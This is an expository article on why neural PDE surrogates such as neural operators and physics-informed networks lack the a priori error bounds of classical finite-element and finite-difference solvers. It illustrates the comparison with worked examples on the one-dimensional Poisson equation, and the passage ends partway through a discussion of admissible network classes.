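# Why neural PDE surrogates lack a priori error bounds, and how they compare with classical solvers

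## What PDE surrogates are and what an error bound promises

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates an unknown function to its rates of change. Engineers and scientists use PDEs to model heat flow, stress in structures, groundwater, fluids and the weather, but outside the simplest cases nobody can write the solution as a formula. A numerical solver computes an approximation, usually by dividing the domain into small cells and solving a large system of equations for the values on them. This can be slow, and some tasks, such as optimizing a design or inferring a material's properties from measurements, need thousands of solutions with slightly different inputs. A surrogate is a fast approximate model that replaces the solver in such work. In *Neural Operator*, Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a network that returned a solution to a fluid-flow problem in 0.005 seconds, compared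 with 2.2 seconds for the conventional solver.

Classical solvers come with theorems that bound the error in advance, but most neural surrogates, though faster, do not. In *Partial Differential Equations in the Age of Machine Learning*, Nooraiepour, Both and colleagues (2026) call classical methods deductive because their error bounds follow from the equation and the discretization. They call machine-learning methods inductive because their accuracy depends on how closely a new problem resembles the training data. That description seems right for networks trained on solved examples. It fits less well for networks trained on the equation alone, and it fails for Gaussian-process solvers, a machine-learning method with convergence theorems.

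### One equation as an example

The differences already show up in a very small problem:

−u″(x) = f(x) for 0 < x < 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

Here f is known and u is the unknown. One can picture a taut string, fixed at both ends, with f the load along it and u the sag. With only one variable this is strictly an ordinary differential equation, but it is also the one-dimensional case of Poisson's equation, a standard test PDE. Kovachki and colleagues use it as a test because the exact solution is available:

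u(x) = ∫₀¹ G(x, y) f(y) dy, where G(x, y) = ½(x + y − |y − x|) − xy.

The function G is the problem's Green's function, the sag at x caused by a unit point load at y. Under a uniform load f = 1, the formula gives u(x) = x(1 − x)/2, which peaks at 1/8 in the middle of the string.

### Norms and residuals

Let v be an approximate solution and e = v − u its error. Since e is a function, its size can be measured in several ways. The worst-case norm is the largest value of |e(x)| on the interval. The average norm, written L², is the root mean square of e, and it can be small even when the error is large on a narrow stretch. For example, an error of height 1 on a stretch of length 0.0001, and zero elsewhere, has an L² norm of 0.01. Derivative norms (Sobolev norms) also count the errors in u′, u″ and so on, which matters when the user wants a heat flux or a stress as well as a temperature or a displacement.

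Nobody can compute e without knowing u. The residual, by contrast, needs only v. It is what remains when v goes into the equation:

r(x) = −v″(x) − f(x).

Subtracting the true equation gives −e″ = r, so the error solves the same string problem with the residual as its load. If v is zero at both ends, the Green's function formula applies to e. Because G is never negative and its integral over y is x(1 − x)/2, the worst-case error is at most one eighth of the largest residual. This kind of inequality is called a stability estimate. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) gives it for an interval of length L, with the constant L²/8 and an extra term for any boundary mismatch.

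The stability estimate bounds the error by the residual, but a small error does not imply a small residual. For example, v(x) = u(x) + 0.001 sin(100πx) adds a fine ripple to the true solution u. Its worst-case error is 0.001 and its L² error is about 0.0007, but its slope is wrong by up to 0.31 and its residual reaches 99. The stability estimate therefore gives an error bound of 12.3, which is valid but about 12,000 times the actual worst-case error. De Ryck and Mishra (2024) point out in *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* that the well-known theorems that networks can approximate functions closely in the worst-case norm do not show that a network with a small residual exists, because the approximating network may oscillate.

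For a surrogate that accepts many different loads f, we must also choose between measuring the average error over loads and the error on the worst load. Kovachki and colleagues train for the average, under a chosen probability distribution of inputs, and their network reached an average relative test error of 10⁻⁷ on the string problem. They also gave a way to bound the worst-case error. Their network for this problem replaces G with a single learned kernel. If that kernel is within ε/M of G everywhere, the error is at most ε for every load of L² size at most M. They plotted the two kernels side by side and found a close match. They could make this comparison because G is known here, but it rarely is for the problems people want surrogates for.

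### Three ways to produce an answer

A neural operator is a network that maps the input function f to the solution u. It is trained on pairs of a load and its solution, which normally come from a classical solver. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the network's output and the known solution. A typical layer integrates its input against a learned kernel, in imitation of the Green's function formula, and applies a simple nonlinear function at each point. For the string problem, Kovachki and colleagues used 1,000 examples on a grid of 85 points. Solving for a new load then takes one pass through the network. Jha (2025), in *From Theory to Application*, tested three such architectures on heat and elasticity problems and found high accuracy on inputs drawn like the training data, but large errors on inputs with higher frequencies or larger magnitudes.

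A physics-informed neural network (PINN) represents the solution for one load f, taking a position x as input and returning v(x). Training it requires the equation, the load, the boundary values and a set of sample points, but no solved examples. Training minimizes the average of r(xᵢ)² over the sample points plus a weighted penalty for missing the boundary values, here v(0)² + v(1)². Automatic differentiation computes v″ exactly from the network's formula. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes a PINN without measured data as more a meshless numerical solver than machine learning, closely related to older methods that enforce the equation at scattered points. A basic PINN must be retrained for every new load, so it is a surrogate only in a loose sense.

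A Gaussian-process solver starts from a probability distribution over functions. The user picks a covariance function k(x, x′), or kernel, which sets how strongly the values of u at two points vary together and so how smooth u is likely to be. The solver then conditions this distribution on −u″(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) at n chosen points and on u(0) = u(1) = 0. Because the equation is linear in u, this requires solving only one linear system with n + 2 unknowns. The result is a mean function, which serves as the answer, and a variance at every x. Of all the functions in the kernel's function space that meet the n + 2 conditions, the mean has the smallest norm. Unlike a network's training problem, this minimization problem has a single solution, which linear algebra finds directly.

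### Four kinds of promise

People speak of all these methods as having "guarantees", and the word covers at least four different things.

An a priori bound limits the error before the problem is solved. For the string problem, given exact arithmetic and exact integrals of f, the finite-element method with straight-line pieces on cells of width h has an error of at most (h²/8) · max|f| at any point. With loads no larger than 1 and a hundred cells, the error is at most 0.0000125. Anyone who knows the size of f can calculate this bound and reduce it by choosing a smaller h. The bound holds for each load separately. The string is a convenient case because the constant in such bounds normally involves derivatives of the unknown solution, and here u″ = −f. In harder problems, the user often knows the convergence rate (halving h quarters the error) but not the constant.

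An a posteriori bound is computed after the approximate solution, without knowing the true one, and applies only to that approximate solution. Hsiang and colleagues computed one for a small neural operator trained on the string problem. For one fixed load, they enclosed the residual over the whole interval, found that it was at most 0.1105, and obtained a worst-case error bound of 0.0162, most of it from the residual and the rest from the boundary mismatch. The actual error was 0.0031, so the bound was about five times the actual error but still usable. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, had earlier derived bounds for PINNs that also do not require the true solution. An a posteriori bound gives no assurance, before training, of how small it will be. A user who needs 0.001 and gets 0.0162 can train again, or train a larger network, and recompute the bound.

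A coverage statement says how often an error band contains the true solution. After training, the user compares the surrogate with held-out solved cases and attaches a band that contains the true solution in, say, 90% of new cases drawn the same way as those calibration cases. The user can't tell from this whether a particular load belongs to the other 10%. Widening the band increases coverage but doesn't reduce the surrogate's error. The variance from a Gaussian-process solver looks similar on a plot, but it describes functions drawn from the assumed prior, and the true solution may not resemble them.

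An existence theorem guarantees that some network has a small error. De Ryck and Mishra quote one for networks with two hidden layers and the smooth activation function tanh. If u has s bounded derivatives in d dimensions, then for every width N some such network has an error, measured in derivatives up to order k < s, of at most a constant times N to the power −(s − k)/d, up to logarithmic factors. For the string problem with a load that has two bounded derivatives, s is 4, d is 1 and the residual involves k = 2, so some network of width N has a residual of order 1/N². This resembles an a priori bound with explicit constants and N in the role of 1/h, but it applies to a network that somebody would have to find, and training may return a different one. Kovachki and colleagues prove that for any desired accuracy there is a neural operator that achieves it, on average over inputs or uniformly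 over a compact set of them. They leave open how large the error is for a given number of parameters or training examples, which are the numbers a user knows.

### Three sources of error

De Ryck and Mishra make the gap between the existing network and the trained one precise. Write E(v) for the PINN loss with exact integrals over the whole interval and Eₛ(v) for the same loss on the sample points, both as root mean squares. Let v̂ be a good network of the kind that the existence theorem supplies, and v the trained one. Then E(v) is at most the sum of three terms:

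- the approximation error E(v̂), which reflects the limits of the network class
- the sampling error, twice the largest gap between E and Eₛ over all networks in the class
- the optimization error Eₛ(v) − Eₛ(v̂), the amount by which training fell short of the good network on the sample points

A stability estimate then converts a bound on E(v) into a bound on the solution error. The existence theorem controls only the approximation error.

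The string example shows how large the sampling term can be. With sample points at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, the function v(x) = u(x) + 5 sin(100πx) has a PINN loss of exactly zero, because the added ripple and its second derivative vanish at every sample point and at both ends. Yet v is wrong by up to 5. This is why Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) can write in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* that a small training residual guarantees nothing about accuracy, although a small residual everywhere does guarantee it for this equation. More sample points help only if something prevents the network from oscillating between them. Numerical integration with n points in one dimension typically has an error of order 1/n², but the constant depends on the derivatives of the squared residual, which are unbounded for a general network class.

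Neural operators have the same three sources of error, except that training examples replace sample points. The sampling error is then the gap between the operator's performance on its training examples and its performance on all the loads it might be given.

### The question

We can ask which of the four promises hold for each family, and in particular whether the user can lower a guaranteed error by changing a parameter. This requires a number n that the user controls and a bound B(n, f) that the user can evaluate before solving. The error of the answer the method actually returns must be at most B(n, f), and B(n, f) must shrink to zero as n grows. A weaker version requires only a known rate, and the constant can be unknown.

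For finite elements, n is the number of cells. For a Gaussian-process solver, it is the number of points at which the equation must hold. Grid size does not work as n for a neural operator, because Kovachki and colleagues found that the error levels off above zero once the grid is fine enough. This error remains because the network has finitely many parameters and was trained on finitely many examples. A PINN has at least three candidates for n: the width of the network, the number of sample points and the length of training. Raising one leaves the error from the other two in place, so a bound would have to cover all three. Training is the hardest to cover because the loss is generally not convex and gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. De Ryck and Mishra identify training error as a key bottleneck for the whole approach.

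## What classical convergence theory guarantees

For the string problem, the finite-element method has an error bound B(n, f) that meets all the requirements. Its proof has two steps, which most error analyses for steady problems also follow. The first shows that the computed solution is about as close to the true solution as any function of the chosen type can be. The second shows that some function of that type is close to the true solution, with an error that depends on the cell width. For time-dependent problems, the proof usually shows instead that a scheme makes only a small error in each time step and that later steps do not amplify it much.

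### Finite elements on the string

Multiplying −u″ = f by a function v that is zero at both ends, and integrating by parts, gives

∫₀¹ u′(x) v′(x) dx = ∫₀¹ f(x) v(x) dx.

The true solution satisfies this identity for every such v with a square-integrable slope. To get a problem that a computer can solve, the finite-element method divides the interval into cells of width at most h. Its solution comes from the trial set V, which contains the continuous functions that are straight on each cell and zero at both ends. The finite-element solution uₕ is the member of V that satisfies the identity for every v in V. With ten equal cells, the heights at the nine interior grid points determine a member of V, so finding uₕ means solving nine linear equations for those nine heights.

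Write e = uₕ − u for the error and ‖·‖ for the L² norm. Since u and uₕ both satisfy the identity for every v in V, subtracting gives ∫ e′v′ dx = 0 for all of them. This property, Galerkin orthogonality, works like a right angle. For any v in V the difference v − uₕ is also in V, so Pythagoras's theorem applies:

‖(v − u)′‖² = ‖(uₕ − u)′‖² + ‖(v − uₕ)′‖².

Hence ‖e′‖ ≤ ‖(v − u)′‖ for every v in V. This is Céa's lemma, which Jean Céa proved in his 1964 thesis. No function in V is closer to u in slope than uₕ is, even though uₕ is computed without using u.

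For the second step we need only one function in V that is demonstrably close to u. The convenient choice is the interpolant Iu, which joins the true values at the grid points with straight lines. On each cell u − Iu vanishes at both ends, so it is a sum of sine waves that fit the cell. The slowest of these has a slope h/π times the size of its second derivative, and the faster ones have a smaller ratio. So ‖(u − Iu)′‖ ≤ (h/π)‖u″‖. By Céa's lemma the same bound holds for ‖e′‖, and since u″ = −f,

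‖e′‖ ≤ (h/π)‖f‖.

This bounds the error in the slope. A second argument, the Aubin–Nitsche duality trick, bounds the error in u itself. Let w be the sag of the same string under the load e, so that −w″ = e. Then

‖e‖² = ∫ e(−w″) dx = ∫ e′w′ dx = ∫ e′(w − Iw)′ dx ≤ ‖e′‖ · (h/π)‖w″‖ = (h/π)‖e′‖‖e‖.

The third expression equals the fourth because Iw is in V and ∫ e′v′ dx = 0 there. Dividing by ‖e‖ and inserting the slope bound gives

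‖e‖ ≤ (h/π)²‖f‖.

The bound can be checked on the load f(x) = π² sin(πx), which has an L² norm of about 6.98 and gives the exact solution u(x) = sin(πx). The bound is 0.0071 for h = 0.1 and 0.0018 for h = 0.05. The true error at h = 0.1 is about 0.0064, so the bound is about 11% too high. A user who needs an L² error below 10⁻⁶ under this load can calculate in advance that 841 cells are enough.

The bound also holds for loads that are zero at every grid point. Suppose the true solution is sin(20πx) and the cells have width 0.05. The solution is zero at every grid point, and uₕ is zero everywhere, much as the earlier PINN had a loss of zero but was wrong by up to 5. The load is 400π² sin(20πx), and its L² norm is about 2,790, so the bound is 0.71, which is exactly the L² error. The PINN loss depended only on values at the sample points, whereas ‖f‖ also depends on the load between them.

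### The same bound in two and three dimensions

The argument carries over to Poisson's equation on a convex region. In more than one dimension, f fixes only the sum of the second derivatives of u in the coordinate directions, but the Miranda–Talenti inequality bounds all the second derivatives by f when the region is convex. In *Explicit Consistency Error Estimate for Finite Element Solutions of the Poisson Equation*, Su (2025) worked out every constant for convex regions in two and three dimensions.

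Su's bound adds up three errors. One comes from replacing a curved region with a polygon or polyhedron, another from replacing f with a simpler function fₕ that the code can integrate, and the last from the finite elements. In two dimensions, if no triangle in the mesh has an obtuse angle, the finite element term is at most 0.1834 h²‖fₕ‖, where h is the longest edge. The constant for the string was 1/π², or about 0.101.

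As a test, Su solved the equation with f = 1 on the unit disk, where the exact solution is (1 − r²)/4 at distance r from the center. With a 10-sided polygon in place of the disk, the bound was 0.240 and the actual error 0.048. With 50 sides, they were 0.0167 and 0.0021. The bound was about five times the actual error in the first case and eight times in the second, but a user could compute it from the mesh and the load alone.

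### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because the problem and the method supply a good deal:

- **Stability of the problem.** The integral of (e′)² must control the error. For general equations Céa's lemma has a constant on the right-hand side, which measures how far the equation departs from this ideal.
- **A linear trial set.** The right-angle argument needs v − uₕ to lie in V whenever v and uₕ do. V must also contain only functions that the identity allows, here continuous ones that vanish at the ends.
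- **An exactly solved discrete problem.** uₕ must satisfy all the equations, not just make their residuals small. The equations are linear and have exactly one solution, so a user can check how nearly a computed answer satisfies them and continue iterating if necessary.
- **Exact data.** The proof takes the integrals of f and the shape of the region as exact. If a code evaluates f only at the grid points, it can't distinguish 400π² sin(20πx) from no load at all.
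- **An approximation estimate.** V must contain a function close to u, with a known rate in h. Interpolation supplies one explicitly.
- **Regularity.** The second derivatives of u must be finite in the L² norm and bounded in terms of f.

Users can relax some of these assumptions and still bound the added error. On the string, replacing f with fₕ adds at most ‖f − fₕ‖/π² to the L² error. Chamoin and Legoll (2021), in *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations*, leave out errors from geometry, numerical integration and iterative solvers, and refer to separate work on solver errors. Su includes geometry and integration errors but leaves out rounding errors. If the trial set is not linear, however, the right-angle argument fails.

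### Consistency and stability for problems in time

*Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations* (Lax and Richtmyer, 1956) gives the standard result for equations that evolve in time. It considers a linear equation du/dt = Au, where A contains the derivatives in space, and a scheme that advances the approximate solution by one time step Δt at a time, with the grid spacing shrinking as Δt does. The equivalence theorem assumes that the problem is well posed and the scheme is consistent. A problem is well posed if solutions exist for enough initial states to approximate any other, and a change in the initial state changes the solution by at most a fixed multiple of that change up to the final time T. A scheme is consistent if a single step from a smooth true solution makes an error that shrinks faster than Δt.

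A scheme is stable if there is one constant K such that the scheme never amplifies any initial state by more than a factor of K up to time T, however small the steps. By the Lax equivalence theorem, a consistent scheme for a well-posed linear problem converges from every initial state if and only if it is stable.

To see why stability is sufficient, suppose each step makes a new error of at most εΔt, which later steps amplify by at most a factor of K. Over at most T/Δt steps, the total error is at most KεT, and consistency lets us make ε as small as we like by shrinking Δt. For the converse, Lax and Richtmyer use the principle of uniform boundedness, a theorem about linear operators. It implies that if the computed solutions remain bounded for each initial state separately, one constant bounds the amplification for all of them. An unstable scheme may still converge from special initial states,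 but Lax and Richtmyer note that rounding errors would probably drive the computation away from the true solution.

The heat equation ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² shows how much depends on stability. Take a rod with both ends at temperature zero. A simple scheme replaces the value at each grid point with

(1 − 2λ)uⱼ + λuⱼ₋₁ + λuⱼ₊₁, where λ = Δt/Δx².

If λ is at most 1/2, the three weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Each new value is then a weighted average of old ones, so the largest absolute value cannot grow, and K = 1 in the worst-case norm. If λ = 1, a pattern that alternates in sign from one grid point to the next grows about threefold at every step. With Δx = 0.01 and Δt = 0.0001, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in that pattern would exceed 10³¹ after 100 steps, at time 0.01. The scheme is consistent in both cases, but refining the grid with λ fixed at 1 makes the result worse because it takes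 more steps to reach the same time.

We can also bound the stable version's error before running it. Taylor expansion shows that the error added per unit of time is at most (Δt/2 + Δx²/12) times the largest absolute value of the fourth derivative of u in x. If the initial condition is sin(πx), that value never exceeds π⁴. With Δx = 0.1 and Δt = 0.005, the bound at time 0.1 is 0.033, and the actual error is about 0.006.

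In a survey of numerical methods for nonlinear PDEs, Tadmor (2012) states the theorem with a convergence rate. If a stable scheme has a local error of order r, its solution also converges at order r. He points out that the theorem makes proving stability, which depends only on the scheme, the main task in proving convergence. Consistency, which compares the scheme with the equation, is usually easy to check.

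### How users get reliability in practice

Few users calculate the constants in the error bounds. They rely on knowing that the numerical solution converges under refinement, and at what rate, because this lets them reduce the error and estimate it.

Raising the polynomial degree often reduces the error more than shrinking the cells. With pieces of degree p, Chamoin and Legoll give a rate of hᵖ for the error in the energy norm (for the string, the L² norm of e′) and hᵖ⁺¹ for the L² error, provided u is smooth enough. For u = sin(πx), ten cells with straight pieces give a slope error of about 0.20. Doubling the number of cells reduces it to 0.10, while keeping ten cells and using parabolic pieces reduces it to about 0.008. Both refinements require 19 unknowns. Spectral methods use polynomials or waves that span the whole region. If the solution is analytic, their error falls faster than any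 fixed inverse power of the number of unknowns.

Comparing two grids gives an estimate of the error that requires no constant at all. This is Richardson extrapolation. If the energy error falls as hᵅ and a finer grid of width h* contains all the points of the coarser one, then the error on the coarser grid is approximately

‖e′‖ ≈ ‖(uₕ* − uₕ)′‖ / √(1 − (h*/h)²ᵅ).

For u = sin(πx) with h = 0.1 and h* = 0.05, the two solutions differ by 0.174 in slope. The formula divides this difference by √(3/4) to give an error estimate of 0.2010. This is slightly below the true error of 0.2011, so the estimate is not an upper bound. It also assumes that both grids are fine enough for the error to follow the predicted rate. When the exact solution is sin(20πx), the computed solutions for h = 0.1 and h = 0.05 are both zero, so the estimated error is also zero.

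Other estimators need only one grid. Engineers often use the Zienkiewicz–Zhu method, which smooths the computed flux (for the string, the slope) and estimates the error as the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed versions. The method takes little computation, but its accuracy depends on the smoothed flux being much closer to the true flux than the unsmoothed one, and Chamoin and Legoll call it hazardous near singularities such as cracks.

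Residual-based estimators use the equation instead. In each cell they combine the size of the residual inside it, weighted by the cell's width, with the jumps in flux across its edges. A theorem bounds the energy error by a constant times the sum, but in two and three dimensions the constant is usually unknown, and worst-case values for it tend to be very pessimistic. The string is again easier. There the edge terms drop out and the constant is 1/π, so for straight pieces the estimator is

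‖e′‖² ≤ Σ (h_K/π)²‖f‖²_K,

where the sum runs over the cells K and ‖f‖_K is the L² size of the load on that cell.

Even with an unknown constant, the separate terms show where the cells should be smaller. An adaptive code solves the problem, computes the terms, splits the cells with the largest terms and repeats until the estimate falls below a tolerance. If the load acts only between x = 0.4 and x = 0.5 on a mesh of 100 equal cells, splitting the ten loaded cells halves the bound with 110 cells, whereas uniform refinement needs 200 cells for the same reduction.

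A third kind of estimator removes the constant. For the string, integration by parts gives ‖e′‖ ≤ ‖p − uₕ′‖ for any function p that balances the load exactly, meaning −p′ = f, and the user can compute the right-hand side. In two and three dimensions, such a balanced flux is hard to find, and codes construct it by solving small problems on patches of cells. Chamoin and Legoll show that for linear diffusion problems the result is a guaranteed upper bound and exceeds the true error by at most a factor independent of cell size. This bound is very close to a certificate, which would also have to include the errors from integration, geometry and the linear solver. Certified reduced-basis methods, classical surrogates built from a few stored solutions, apply a posteriori bounds to new inputs.

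### Where the bounds weaken

The most common objection to a priori bounds is that they usually depend on the unknown solution. Chamoin and Legoll call this the main drawback, and add that even a bound that can be estimated tends to be far too high. Su's results are an exception for one equation on convex regions. For most other problems, only the convergence rate is usable, but a user can test it by solving on three grids and checking whether the differences between successive solutions shrink by the expected factor.

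The constant in Céa's lemma can also be large. If a material's conductivity varies by a factor of a million from place to place, as rock permeability may, the constant is about 1,000 in the ordinary derivative norm. It is still 1 in the energy norm, which weights each slope by the local conductivity. The constant is a more serious problem when a fluid carries heat or a pollutant much faster than either diffuses. It then grows with the ratio of transport to diffusion, which can reach 10⁶ to 10⁸. The poor bound reflects a real weakness in the method, since the standard finite-element solution oscillates unphysically on coarse meshes. The theorem guarantees accuracy only for extremely small cells.

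#### Corners

A corner that points into the region, like the inner corner of an L-shaped room, violates the regularity assumption. Near a corner with an interior angle of 270 degrees, the solution of Poisson's equation typically behaves like r^(2/3), where r is the distance to the corner. Its second derivatives grow so fast that their L² norm is infinite, even if the load is smooth. On uniform meshes, the energy error then falls as h^(2/3) instead of h, and the L² error as h^(4/3) instead of h². Reducing the energy error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many cells in two dimensions, compared with 100 times for a convex region.

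Céa's lemma still holds because it does not require a smooth solution, and the method still converges. Adaptive refinement, which concentrates small cells at the corner, restores the usual convergence rate, measured against the number of cells. In *Verified eigenvalue evaluation for Laplacian over polygonal domain of arbitrary shape*, Liu and Oishi (2012) derived explicit a priori error estimates using constants such as 0.493h, which bounds the slope error of interpolation on a right triangle with legs of length h. Such constants are not enough by themselves where the second derivatives are not square-integrable. According to Su, Liu's method then obtains a computable bound by solving two finite-element problems of different types.

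#### Shocks

Some nonlinear equations, such as those for gas flow, develop jumps even from smooth initial states. Whether numerical solutions converge then depends on the norm used to measure the error. Suppose a numerical solution replaces a jump of height 1 with a straight ramp across one cell of width h. The worst-case error is 1/2 however small h is, but the L² error, √(h/12), and the average absolute error, h/4, both shrink to zero with h. At h = 0.01, these two errors are 0.029 and 0.0025.

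For nonlinear problems, Tadmor explains, the theory guarantees less. As long as the solution is smooth, a theorem of Gilbert Strang extends linear stability to the nonlinear equation, and the usual convergence rates hold. Otherwise, often nobody has proved that the PDE itself is well posed, so analysts have no stability estimate to reproduce for the scheme. They then show only that the numerical solutions remain bounded in a strong enough norm. It follows that some sequence of ever finer solutions converges, and consistency implies that its limit solves the equation, but the argument gives no convergence rate.

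The Lax–Wendroff theorem is weaker still. It says that if a scheme that conserves mass, momentum and energy converges, its limit is a weak solution, which satisfies the equation in integral form and may contain jumps. It doesn't show that the scheme converges, or which weak solution it approaches when the equation has several. Theory does give a convergence rate for a single conservation law, where the simplest stable schemes have an average absolute error of order √h or better. Tadmor notes that when a jump spoils the pointwise accuracy of a spectral method, the computed solution can still be highly accurate in weaker norms, and postprocessing can then extract that accuracy.

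#### Chaotic flows

Lax and Richtmyer fix the final time T and let the step shrink. They do not consider a fixed step and a growing time, as in a climate simulation. In a chaotic system nearby states separate exponentially, so K also grows exponentially with T. If the distance grows by a factor of e per unit of time, K is around 10¹³ at T = 30. The bound still holds as long as the solution is smooth, but it is useless for any practical step. Halving the step of a second-order scheme divides the error by four, which extends the accurate forecast by only ln 4, or about 1.4 units of time. For long runs users normally want averages and other statistics rather than the exact state, and the equivalence theorem does not cover those.

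#### Many dimensions

The theorem may hold in high dimensions, but the grids it requires are too large to use in practice. Nooraiepour and colleagues give the example of an option whose price depends on 20 assets. A grid with 100 points per asset has 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ values, far more than any computer can store, and halving the cell width would multiply that by about a million. Grids can also become too large in three dimensions. To resolve the smallest eddies in a turbulent flow, a simulation needs a number of grid points that grows as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. At a Reynolds number of one million, that is roughly 3 × 10¹³ points. This obstacle is specific to methods that fill the region with a grid. For some linear equations, including this option-pricing equation, averaging over random paths gives the solution at a single point, with a statistical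 error that falls as one over the square root of the number of paths in any dimension.

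## Why the classical proof fails for a neural network

The finite-element proof uses a linear trial set and a discrete problem that linear algebra can solve, and a PINN has neither. Kernel collocation is a closer classical relative of the PINN, because both work with residuals at scattered points, while finite elements work with integrals. Kernel collocation also has a convergence proof. Ling, Ma and Sun (2026), in *Stable Admissible Neural Classes and Convergent Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, go through that proof with a neural network in place of the kernel functions. They consider linear elliptic equations, such as Poisson's equation, in up to three dimensions with given boundary values. Two steps of the proof fail for an ordinary network. Ling and colleagues restore them by narrowing the class of networks, but they assume that training finds the best network in the class. Whether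 it does is a separate problem.

### The proof for kernel collocation

In kernel collocation, the user picks a set of centers in the region and places a copy of one bump-shaped function at each. The trial set V contains all weighted sums of these copies. The solution u satisfies Au = f, where A is a linear operator (for the string, Au = −u″). Because A is linear, the residual of a trial function v is Av − f = A(v − u). The loss of v is J(v − u), where J(w) is a weighted sum of the squares of Aw at the interior sample points and the squares of w at the boundary points. The method finds the v in V with the smallest loss by solving a linear least-squares problem.

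To prove that this v is close to u, we have to get from the sample points to the whole region. Write ‖w‖₂ for the norm that counts w and its derivatives up to second order, and ‖w‖ₘ for the one that goes up to order m. A stability estimate bounds ‖w‖₂ by the size of Aw over the region and the size of w on the boundary. Replacing these two quantities with sampled values leaves a remainder:

‖w‖₂² ≤ C · J(w) + C · h^(2m−4) · ‖w‖ₘ².

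Here C is a constant and h is the fill distance, the largest distance from any point to the nearest sample point. The remainder accounts for how large w may be between the sample points, and it is small only if the high derivatives of w are not too large.

If the centers are about q apart, every w in V satisfies the inverse inequality ‖w‖ₘ ≤ C · q^(2−m) · ‖w‖₂. Roughly, a sum of bumps spaced q apart can't oscillate much faster than once per distance q. The remainder is then at most a constant times (h/q)^(2m−4) · ‖w‖₂². If the sample points are dense enough compared with the centers, this is less than half of ‖w‖₂², and we can move it to the left-hand side to get ‖w‖₂² ≤ 2C · J(w) for every w in V.

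This inequality does not apply to the error v − u, because u is usually not in V. Let ṽ be a member of V that approximation theory shows to be close to u. Since V is linear, it also contains v − ṽ, and so

‖v − ṽ‖₂² ≤ 2C · J(v − ṽ) ≤ 4C · (J(v − u) + J(ṽ − u)) ≤ 8C · J(ṽ − u).

The last step holds because no member of V has a smaller loss than v. The right-hand side shrinks as the centers become denser, so v converges to u.

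The string problem shows the same mechanism with sine waves in place of kernels. Let V contain all combinations of sin(πx), sin(2πx) and so on up to sin(99πx), and let the sample points be 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99. For every w in V, the sum of w″(xᵢ)² over the sample points, divided by 100, equals the integral of w″² exactly. The earlier example of a PINN with zero loss and an error of 5 used the ripple sin(100πx), the first wave not in V.

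Both conditions are needed because the loss is sampled. If it used exact integrals, the stability estimate would apply to v − u directly, and the function with the smallest loss would be about as accurate as the trial set allows, even if that set were nonlinear.

### What a network of fixed size lacks

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons is a sum of N terms of the form c · tanh(ax + b), plus a constant. The difference of two such networks has 2N neurons, and usually no network with N neurons equals it. For N = 1, tanh(x) − tanh(2x) rises, falls and rises again, while a single neuron can only rise or only fall. On its own this would be a minor problem, because a stability result for networks with 2N neurons would cover the differences. A user can also restore linearity by fixing the hidden weights and training only the outer ones, but then the hidden neurons can no longer adapt to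 the solution.

The lack of an inverse inequality is more serious. Fixing N limits the number of neurons but not the size of their weights. The function tanh(kx) stays between −1 and 1 for every k, but its slope at zero is k, so no constant that depends only on N can bound a network's derivatives in terms of its values.

Suppose a network for the string represents the true solution plus the error

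e(x) = 10x − 5 − 5 tanh(4000(x − 0.505)).

This error is zero at both ends. It rises in a straight line to about 5, drops to about −5 between the sample points 0.50 and 0.51, and rises back to zero. Its second derivative reaches about 60 million inside the drop but is no larger than about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at any sample point. The PINN loss is therefore practically zero, although the L² error is 2.9. A network can produce this error with only one steep neuron and one nearly linear one, whereas the ripple needed a hundred half-waves. Adding sample points does not rule out such an error, since a steeper neuron can always fit the drop between two of them.

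Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, prove a general version of this. They consider PINNs that also fit measurements, and construct sequences of networks whose sampled loss approaches zero while the loss over the whole region tends to infinity. The networks approach step functions that pass through the measurements. Their derivatives approach zero at the sample points but grow without bound between them, and their weights also grow without bound.

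This also happens in trained networks. On certain simple equations, PINNs reach a low loss but a wrong solution, and researchers had mostly responded with new architectures and optimizers. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, plotted the residual over the whole region and found it small at the sample points but not elsewhere. Regularization removed the failures. Their best version extends double backpropagation to penalize rapid changes in the residuals. On four standard failure cases, it matched or beat the best earlier results using an ordinary architecture and up to 23 times fewer sample points. The penalty plays a role similar to that of an inverse inequality, but they present it as regularization, not as part of a convergence proof.

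### Restricting the class of networks

Ling and colleagues avoid differences of networks by requiring each network's residual r = Av − f to satisfy an inverse inequality. Since r = A(v − u), the stability estimate then applies to the error v − u without using ṽ.

They first assign the network a length scale, h_θ, which is a constant times P^(−1/d) for P parameters in d dimensions. This is roughly the cell width of a grid with P cells. A network is admissible if

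‖r‖₂ ≤ (c / h_θ) · ‖r‖₁,

where ‖r‖₁ counts r and its first derivatives and c is a threshold that the user chooses. The boundary residual must satisfy the same condition. For the string with c = 1 and h_θ = 0.02, the ratio of the two norms may be at most 50. The ripple sin(100πx) gives a ratio of about 314, and the steep drop gives about 9,500, so both networks are inadmissible.

A larger network has a smaller h_θ, and its residual may vary faster. The sample points then have to be closer together, so that the ratio of fill distance to h_θ stays below a fixed limit. In two dimensions, a network with four times as many parameters needs about four times as many interior sample points. When the ratio is below the limit, the squared error of every admissible network, measured in ‖·‖₂, is at most a constant times its loss.

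The admissible class depends on the load and the boundary values because the residual depends on them. A network may be admissible for one load but not for another, whereas the same finite-element or kernel space can be used for all loads.

#### Building a good network inside the class

The restriction would be useless if it excluded every accurate network. Approximation theorems supply an accurate tanh network, but its residual could be small and jagged, which would make the ratio too large. Ling and colleagues correct this by adding a thin, smooth ridge, built from two spare neurons in each hidden layer, that makes the residual slightly larger. The ridge's width is a fixed multiple of h_θ, which keeps its own ratio within the threshold, and its height is just large enough to dominate the jagged part.

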